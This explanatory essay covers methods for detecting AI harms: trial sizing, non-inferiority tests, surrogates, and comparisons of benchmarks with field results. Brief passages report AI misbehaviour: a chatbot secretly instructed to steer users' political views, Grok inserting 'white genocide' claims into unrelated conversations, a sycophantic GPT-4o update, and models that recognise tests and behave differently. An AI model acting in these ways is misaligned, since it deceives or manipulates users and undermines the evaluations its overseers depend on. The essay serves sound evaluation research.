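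A decline in unaided performance is not always harmful. In a letter about the Polish study with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may practise one task less because a reliable tool does it, and pay more attention to others. The decline becomes dangerous when the tool fails or misleads doctors who can no longer manage without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off.

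### Trials of wellbeing

Some of the harms people fear from chatbots, such as loneliness and dependence, develop outside the conversation. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, studied these harms in a four-week trial with 981 people who used ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and separately to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The outcomes were loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

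OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* summarises the findings:

| What differed between people | Randomised? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Text or voice | Yes | The engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text |
| Type of conversation | Yes | Personal conversations went with more loneliness, but with less dependence and problematic use at moderate levels of use |
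| Time spent with the chatbot | No | Longer daily use went with worse outcomes |
| Tendency to get attached, or to see the AI as a friend | No | Both went with worse outcomes |

The link with heavy use is only a correlation, since lonely people may have longer conversations. Even the randomised comparisons become less certain when they depend on how much people used the chatbot, because usage time wasn't randomised. For example, voice users did better than text users with brief use but worse with prolonged use, which could reflect differences between light and heavy users.

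Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also couldn't show whether they were lonelier than they would have been without it. The French trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), had a control group that carried on as usual. The treatment group was asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with a chatbot for 28 days. Loneliness and depressive feelings rose, life satisfaction fell, and people ate more dinners alone.

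*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the treatment group, half of the 12,365 participants, rated its conversations with AI as more pleasant than the control group did. A company that measured only enjoyment would have drawn the wrong conclusion, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. The researchers can't test that explanation directly because they did not collect the conversations.

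The French trial is good evidence that instructing people to talk to a chatbot harmed them on average, but the effect could be small. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which is only 0.12 points on the 0–10 life satisfaction scale if the standard deviation is 2 points. The control group also had no daily task, so part of the harm may have come from thinking about personal problems every day rather than from the chatbot. Many participants might never have chosen to have such conversations, so the average may not apply to people who seek out a chatbot for company.

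*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion from shorter experiments. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* carries the abstract of a two-week study that gave each of 296 first-year university students one of three daily tasks: texting a supportive chatbot, texting a randomly chosen fellow student or writing a short journal entry. Osmonbekov reports that loneliness fell among those who texted another student but not among those who texted the chatbot. Comparing the chatbot only with the journal would not have shown what students might lose by texting a chatbot instead of each other.

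## Sizing a study for rare and slow harms

A study can measure the right outcome and still miss a harm because it had too few participants or ended too soon. The French trial of chatbot conversations had over 12,000 participants so that it could detect a small change in feelings that nearly everyone has. Detecting a harm that affects one person in 10,000 requires a much larger study.

### How many people a rare harm requires

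Suppose a share p₀ of people suffer the harm without the AI and a share p₁ suffer it with the AI. A randomised study with two equal groups needs roughly this many people in each:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, z_α is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real, z_β is 0.84. If an AI doubles the rate of harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the formula gives:

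n = 7.85 × 0.00029995 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

A study of that size would have about 24 cases in the control group and 47 in the AI group. Its power depends mainly on the number of cases, so a harm that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many people:

| Rate of harm without the AI | People per group to detect a doubling | People per group to detect a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 43,000 |
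| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 431,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 4.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 43 million |

If researchers randomise clinics or teams instead of individuals, they also have to multiply these numbers by the design effect.

The 80% power figure is only a convention. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* that accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a missed effect means treating the false alarm as four times as serious. That weighting is hard to defend when the effect is a serious harm. Raising the power to 90% would take about 315,000 people per group instead of 235,000.

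A small holdout group makes rare harms even harder to detect. For the same doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the numbers are:

| Share of users held back | Total users needed | People in the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 million | 235,000 |
| 10% | 1.4 million | 143,000 |
| 5% | 2.7 million | 136,000 |
| 1% | 13.2 million | 132,000 |

These totals come from a stricter version of the formula, because the simple one is too optimistic when the groups are very unequal. The holdout needs at least 130,000 people, however many use the AI. A company with a million users and a 1% holdout has no realistic chance of detecting this harm. If the AI made no difference, the 10,000 people in the holdout would have about 2 cases on average and about a 14% chance of having none, so finding no cases in the holdout would be weak evidence that the AI was harmful.

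### Finding no cases, or no significant difference

If researchers see no cases of a harm among n people, they can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because the chance that n people all escape a harm with rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. In the Kenyan trial, for example, reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to the AI tool. The AI group had 4,693 patients, so the tool could still cause such an event in up to about 1 in 1,560 patients, even if the reviewers recognised every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

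The rule is less useful for harms that also occur without the treatment. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller's safety in 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, so they added a comparison group of patients who had not received the drug.

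A comparison can also give false reassurance. Suppose 20,000 people have an AI, another 20,000 do not, and the AI doubles a harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000. Researchers would expect 4 cases in the group with the AI and 2 in the other, and they would find no significant difference about 95% of the time. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) note in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful effect or that the study was too small or noisy to detect one.

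A non-inferiority test separates these two possibilities. Before the study, the researchers choose a margin, which is the largest increase in harm they would tolerate. They can claim that the AI is acceptably safe only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies on the safe side of the margin. With a margin of 20%, they would interpret the ratio of the two harm rates as follows:

| 95% interval for the ratio | Conclusion |
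|---|---|
| 0.70 to 1.10 | Any increase is within the margin |
| 1.02 to 1.15 | The AI increases harm, but by less than the margin |
| 0.70 to 1.60 | The study is inconclusive |
| 1.25 to 1.70 | The AI increases harm by more than the margin |

An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in both the first and third rows.

Careless research makes it easier to pass a non-inferiority test. A draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial poor at detecting differences makes treatments look more alike than they are. Suppose an AI raises harm by 30%, but 40% of the control group secretly use it too. The estimated ratio would then be about 1.16 (1.3 / 1.12), which is within a 20% margin.

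Spotify uses non-inferiority tests for its guardrail metrics. A team trying to increase music listening, for instance, might check that podcast listening does not fall by more than a set amount. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) show in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that the significance threshold needs no correction if a launch requires every guardrail to pass. But with ten independent guardrails and 80% power for each, a product that changes none of them would pass all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Raising this to about 80% requires 98% power for each guardrail and roughly twice as many users.

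### The Swedish mammography trial

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. The MASAI trial tested software that scores each mammogram for cancer risk and marks suspicious areas. Two radiologists still read the highest-risk mammograms, but only one read the others, which made up 92% of the total in an early analysis. This cut readings by 44%, but a single radiologist might miss cancers that a second would have caught.

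The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. They usually have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The researchers decided in advance to tolerate at most 20% more interval cancers with AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they set this margin by weighing interval cancers against the radiologists' workload.

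Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The group sizes are from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
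| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.2, so the AI passed the test. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes increases of up to 18%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported a 12% reduction as a finding.

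The AI passed narrowly. A rough calculation from the published rates gives about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, and two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.2. Lång and colleagues had expected at least 80% power from 100,000 women. But at the control group's rate, a standard calculation gives 80% power only if AI prevents nearly a quarter of interval cancers. If AI made no difference, a trial of this size would pass only about 24% of the time, and reaching 80% would take around 270,000 women per group. Low power does not invalidate the result, because it doesn't make a harmful system more likely to pass, but it does mean that a similar trial of an equally safe system could easily fail.

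Choosing the margin is also a value judgement. A 20% increase would mean about 350 extra interval cancers per million women screened, which some patients might not accept in return for a smaller workload.

### Early indicators of slow harms

The Swedish researchers had to wait two years after the last screening for their main outcome. Companies rarely wait that long, so they often use a surrogate, an early outcome that stands in for a late one. They can also combine several early outcomes into a surrogate index. Analysts use past data to learn how the early outcomes predict the late one, predict the late outcome for everyone in a new experiment, and compare the average prediction in the two groups.

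*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) names two assumptions behind this method. Surrogacy means that, once we know the early outcomes S, whether someone had the AI tells us nothing more about the late outcome Y:

Y ⊥ Z given S

Comparability means that early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the new experiment as in the past data. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) adds that surrogacy requires both that the AI's entire effect on the late outcomes passes through the early ones and that no unrecorded factor affects both.

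A homework chatbot can violate these assumptions. Suppose that, in past data, pupils who scored 10 points higher on homework scored 6 points higher on the exam. If a chatbot raises homework scores by 10 points, the index predicts a 6-point gain on the exam. That prediction may be wrong, because the past relationship held when pupils did their own homework. In the Turkish school experiment, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did better on practice problems but worse on the unaided test than pupils without a chatbot.

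A surrogate can point in the wrong direction even when the AI's effect on it is measured accurately. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) gives the example of a streaming service; the numbers here are invented. Loyal subscribers make up 90% of the total. A new feature makes them watch an hour more each week, but 2% of them cancel with or without it. The other 10% are thinking of leaving. The feature makes them watch half an hour less, and their cancellation rate rises from 20% to 26%. Average viewing rises by 0.85 hours a week, which normally predicts fewer cancellations, yet the overall cancellation rate rises from 3.8% to 4.4%.

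Sigerson and colleagues report that workshop participants thought such reversals were overrepresented in published work because they make interesting papers. The 95% agreement between Netflix's two-week and two-month decisions seems to support this view. But *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) also reports that predictions from two weeks of data identified only 65% of the changes that merited a launch on the two-month results, and that 21% of the launches based on those predictions would have been mistakes. These figures imply that about one test in ten merited a launch, so a company that never launched anything would have matched the two-month decisions about 90% of the time.

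A surrogate is more useful as an early warning than as proof of safety. For example, Lång and colleagues note that digital breast tomosynthesis, a more detailed form of mammography, finds more cancers at screening but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some of the extra cancers may never have caused illness.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

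The alternative to a surrogate is to expose people for longer and measure the outcome itself. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

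- One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- Another used the ordinary chatbot.
- The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
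|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

A laboratory study of single conversations would have greatly overstated the danger from this covert campaign, mainly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page for all three groups to create more openings to raise it. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered it.

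Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who heard the chatbot's argument because of their assignment, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark may be less persuasive than a sustained argument. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. In a separate test about social media, run during the first four weeks, the effect of a persuasive chatbot fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations over three weeks.

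Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing. But most people had heard the argument only a few times, so the study is weak evidence about a chatbot that raises politics every day for years. It was also too small to rule out effects that could matter in a close election. With the same design, detecting a one-point shift in support with 80% power would take about 37,000 people. The chatbot's instructions were also deliberately restrained, although people in the covert group were still slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them.

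### Stopping a study early

Researchers running a long study want to check for harm before it ends, but each look at the data adds a chance of a false alarm. If an AI has no effect and researchers test one outcome at the 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. Requiring P < 0.016 at every look brings that chance back to 5%.

For rare events, a simple count may be enough. If two equal groups have the same risk, each new case is equally likely to come from either group, so the chance that the first six all come from the AI group is 1.6% (0.5⁶). A company could decide in advance to stop the study if that happens. The study would then stop 56% of the time if the AI made the harm ten times as common, but only 9% of the time if it made the harm twice as common, so stopping rules of this kind mostly protect people from large effects.

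Researchers can also use normal rates of illness to set limits for halting a trial. *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938* describes a small probiotic trial that would halt for a safety board's review if problems were clearly more than twice as common as in the general population. For 30 people over 56 days, the limits included 29 cases of fever, 15 of vomiting and 3 of sepsis.

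The researchers running the Swedish trial planned a safety check after 80,000 women had enrolled. They could stop the trial if AI-supported screening found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. AI-supported screening found 6.1, against 5.1 in the control group, so the trial continued. The check would have caught a large fall in detection, but a fall from 5 to 3.5 would have passed, and three quarters of the women had already been screened before the check. The researchers also monitored how often radiologists called women back for further tests, since a drop could have been an earlier sign of missed cancers.

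Stopping a study early because the AI seems beneficial can also hide harm. The control group usually gets the AI at that point, so researchers no longer have a group without it to compare against for outcomes that take longer to appear.

### Learning from incidents

Detecting a doubling of a harm that affects one person in ten million would take about 235 million people in each group. Other events happen only once. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Reading the replies was enough to establish this without a control group, but not to determine whether the claims changed anyone's beliefs.

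Medicine handles rare harms partly by collecting reports from patients, doctors and companies after a drug goes on sale. These reports can reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure, but they lack a comparison group, a complete count of cases and often a reliable count of users. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes a partial remedy in which the reported rate is compared with the normal rate among similar people.

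Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and 5 in 10,000 similar people go to hospital with a mental health crisis each year. About 5,000 users would do so even if the chatbot had no effect. If the company receives 100 reports, or 2% of that number, the gap mostly reflects unreported cases rather than crises the chatbot prevented. Newspaper coverage could then triple the number of reports without the chatbot becoming more dangerous. If the chatbot did cause 250 extra crises a year, the company could not detect them from the reports. Reports are much more informative about events that almost never happen without the AI.

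Experts can review each case to see what the AI did and whether the person acted on its advice. A transcript might show that a chatbot recommended a dangerous drug dose just before someone took it. It is much harder to judge whether months of conversation worsened an existing depression, because reviewers can't see how that person would have done without the chatbot. They also can't review cases that nobody reported.

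Post-market surveillance can include studies that follow large numbers of users and non-users through medical records, but people usually aren't assigned to these groups at random. Hammad and colleagues describe patients who take a painkiller for chest pain when a heart attack has already begun, so the drug appears to have caused the attack. Similarly, someone in the first days of a mental health crisis may start talking to a chatbot at night, and the chatbot could then appear to have caused the crisis. A company could avoid this bias by linking a long-term holdout to hospital records, with users' consent, but the holdout would still be too small to detect the rarest harms.

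## Checking field results against offline tests of the same system

Reviewing incidents can only begin after someone may have been hurt. Offline tests can come before a launch, so it would be useful to know how many of the harms that appear in use they could have caught. That requires systems that researchers have studied both ways. Each possible harm then falls into one of four cells:

| | People's use revealed the harm | People's use did not reveal it |
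|---|---|---|
| Offline tests flagged it | A: a correct warning | B: a false alarm, or a harm that the field study missed |
| Offline tests did not flag it | C: a harm that offline tests missed | D: no harm, or a harm that both missed |

Sorting real cases takes some judgement. The sycophantic GPT-4o update belongs in C if we count only its good evaluation scores, but in A if we also count expert testers' impression that it felt slightly off. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers rated about 4% of the sampled advice unsafe or inappropriate but attributed no serious adverse event to the tool. The trial belongs in B, but it was too small to show whether those ratings were a false alarm.

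### Why published cases cannot give a detection rate

Suppose the published record contains 6 cases in A, 4 in B and 14 in C. Offline tests flagged 6 of the 20 harms that appeared in use, or 30%. This is the true detection rate only if offline tests catch the same share of the harms that field studies miss. They probably don't, because both methods tend to miss some harms, such as a slow loss of skill. If all 4 cases in B were real and D contained another 20 harms, offline tests would have caught 10 of 44, or 23%.

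The field record can also make offline tests look worse than they are, because developers often fix the problems these tests find. Suppose 20 new systems would cause harm if launched unchanged. Offline tests catch 15 of them, developers repair those before launch, and field studies find harm from the other 5. The field record then contains five harmful systems with no offline warnings, so the tests appear to have caught 0% of the harmful systems when they actually caught 75%.

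Researchers are also more likely to publish surprising results. If field results and offline tests agree in 80 of 100 comparisons, and researchers publish half of the disagreements but a tenth of the agreements, readers will see 10 disagreements and 8 agreements.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* collects 28 failures that show how benchmarks can mislead. Because all the cases are failures, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Some involve "temporal collapse" (the paper's term), in which evaluators mistake good performance with the AI for a lasting ability. In others, a high average hides failures for particular groups.

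### Chatbots and medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

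The researchers then recruited 1,298 British adults online between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned each to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home except a chatbot, and most searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

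| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 34.5% in every group | Under 44.2% in every group |
| Control group | Odds 1.76 times those of chatbot users (1.45 to 2.13) | No significant difference from chatbot users |

If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, the odds ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name one of the most serious conditions.

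Much of the information was lost in conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their chats with participants, well below their rate when given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers were correct. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

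Bean and colleagues tested whether methods without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They then replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated users chose the right course of action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much better than real people did with the same chatbots.

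The simulations also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. If they had, people would have scored about 10 points higher on a scenario where simulated users scored 10 points higher. People actually scored only 2 to 3 points higher for the course of action and roughly the same for naming conditions. Each estimate rests on only ten scenarios, but none of the intervals extends above about 6 points.

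This was an online experiment with written scenarios, not a deployment. The participants weren't ill, whereas someone with a real headache can notice new symptoms and has more reason to keep asking questions. The chatbots made no detectable difference to where participants chose to seek care, which is probably the decision that matters most to a patient. The models are also more than two years old. Still, the random assignment gives good evidence that these chatbots made people worse at naming conditions in these scenarios, which the exam questions gave no reason to expect.

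In one of the offline tests, the models had the full scenarios but chose the right course of action only 56% of the time on average, so a developer who had run that test would have had reason to hesitate before launch.

In other experiments, people made better use of AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people's scores rose by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with an AI, even with a model that scored below the typical person. In a second dataset, where people received the AI's advice but could not converse with it, they gained nothing on questions the AI got wrong.

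Studies in this literature seem to conflict partly because they use different comparisons. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. Giving people the AI therefore raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

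### Code that passes its tests

Programming benchmarks usually run automated tests on AI-written code. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) checked whether the software's maintainers would accept that code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the problems, without being told who or what had written them.

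The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated scores (95% interval roughly 19 to 30). The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some were just badly written, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the software.

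According to METR's appendix, the gap between the benchmark score and the acceptance rate was 18 points for one project and 43 for another, so no single discount converts one into the other. METR also estimated the length of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the automated tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

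METR doesn't interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what AI can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers can usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two of the projects in its first productivity experiment, in which AI slowed programmers down. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 solutions METR reviewed was ready to use. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 more minutes of human work on average. Such repairs may help explain why programmers could be slower even with a capable model.

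Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests written for a particular change may reject other valid solutions. METR checked a small, non-random sample and found only 1 problem out of 27 where maintainers would have accepted code that the tests rejected.

Records from real projects avoid artificial review conditions. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 attempts by AI agents to make open-source software run faster. Since May 2025, projects have accepted 53% to 69% of each month's attempts. Acceptance was lower in large projects (44%) than in small ones (64%). *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects accepted code written with Claude Code less often than code the same people wrote themselves. People may give AI different tasks from the ones they do themselves, so the gap may not reflect quality alone.

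Acceptance of a fix is also an imperfect measure. Most maintainers in *Merged, Not Measured* gave no reason for their decision, and when the researchers re-ran rejected fixes, most of the claimed improvements did not appear. A maintainer who doesn't measure the software's speed could accept an equally useless fix.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported the model's accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

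Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, compared Epic's figures with those that other researchers had measured in hospitals:

| Epic tool | Reported by Epic | Measured by others |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
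| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |

Epic's sepsis model became a well-known failure after a University of Michigan study found that it missed 67% of cases. But two of Epic's other tools performed almost exactly as the company had reported. Accuracy also varied greatly between hospitals. For the sepsis model, it ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

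In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons for the first version's poor results, including its use of antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect an infection. Epic released a new version in 2022 and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, so Epic's figures were a reasonable guide this time. However, at an alert threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

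These checks measure the models' accuracy in real hospitals, but not their effect on patients. A correct alert changes nothing if the doctor has already started treatment, and frequent false alerts may distract staff from other patients.

### Do benchmark scores predict field effects?

A direct test of whether benchmark scores predict field effects would need both a score and a field estimate for each deployment, with the deployments chosen before anyone knew the results. It would also need more deployments than most researchers could study. With 30 deployments and a correlation of 0.5 between scores and effects, the 95% interval would run from 0.17 to 0.73, so the benchmark might be nearly useless or quite a good guide. Noisy field studies make the relationship harder to see. If half the variation in the estimated effects were sampling error, even a benchmark that predicted the true effects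 perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.71 (√0.5) with the estimates.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) comes closer than most work to checking field results against offline tests, but it tests language models as forecasters. It scores them on how well they predict the results of changes to simulated bank call centres, such as introducing an AI voice agent. The models' ranking closely matched their ranking when they predicted the results of 33 real organisational changes. The benchmark was therefore a good guide to which model forecasts best, though part of the agreement may reflect how well the models estimated their own uncertainty.

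This result is weaker evidence that a simulation can replace a field study. Models from every developer overstated several effects in the simulation, especially the increase in repeat calls after a voice agent took over. The simulator relies on call records from 1999 to 2003 and on assumptions about what AI does, so it could not reveal a side effect that its designers left out.

*LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) sets out conditions under which simulated people could replace real ones when researchers compare methods. One condition is that the evaluation must not depend on knowing which method produced a result. Real users' ratings often fail this condition, because people rate the same advice differently when they believe it came from an AI.

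The tested system may also differ from the one people use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that a model's score through a programming interface may not apply to the chatbot built on it. Kelly and colleagues add that benchmark questions can leak into training data, which raises the score without making the model more useful.

The evidence supports using benchmark scores to decide which systems are worth a field study and which are too poor to launch, but not to estimate the size of a benefit or rule out harm.

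### Harms that are better found offline

Field experiments are poor at finding dangerous behaviour in rare situations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a user in a mental health crisis, and a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 2% of those. In a field experiment with 100,000 conversations, we would expect 10 crises and 0.2 dangerous answers. A tester who simulates 300 crises should see about 6 dangerous answers and has a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one. Simulation puts no real person at risk, and the developer can fix the problem before launch.

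Some field experiments would also be unethical. Researchers can't randomly assign people in crisis to a chatbot suspected of encouraging self-harm, or ask novices to make a dangerous virus to see whether AI helps. In such cases, researchers can only test the model's answers or give people a safer version of the task.

Two studies of whether language models help novices with biology found different results on computer-based tasks and in a physical laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and completed computer-based tasks with or without language models. Access to the models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial in which novices attempted a series of tasks that modelled part of the work of building a virus.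 Access to language models did not increase the share of novices who completed the series.

That puts the warning from the computer tests in cell B, but the trial does not show that it was a false alarm. Few people in either group completed the series, so the trial provided little evidence about that outcome. Those with language models did better at growing cells, one of the tasks in the series, and got further through the procedures. The laboratory trial is better evidence than the computer tests of what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, because practical skill matters in laboratory work.

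Offline tests also have limitations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses simulated conversations as stress tests for harm to users, and cautions that its failure rates don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. In the crisis example, estimating the number of dangerous answers per million conversations requires combining the 2% figure with usage data on how common crises are. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, and the benchmark's creators could not tell how much this affected their results.
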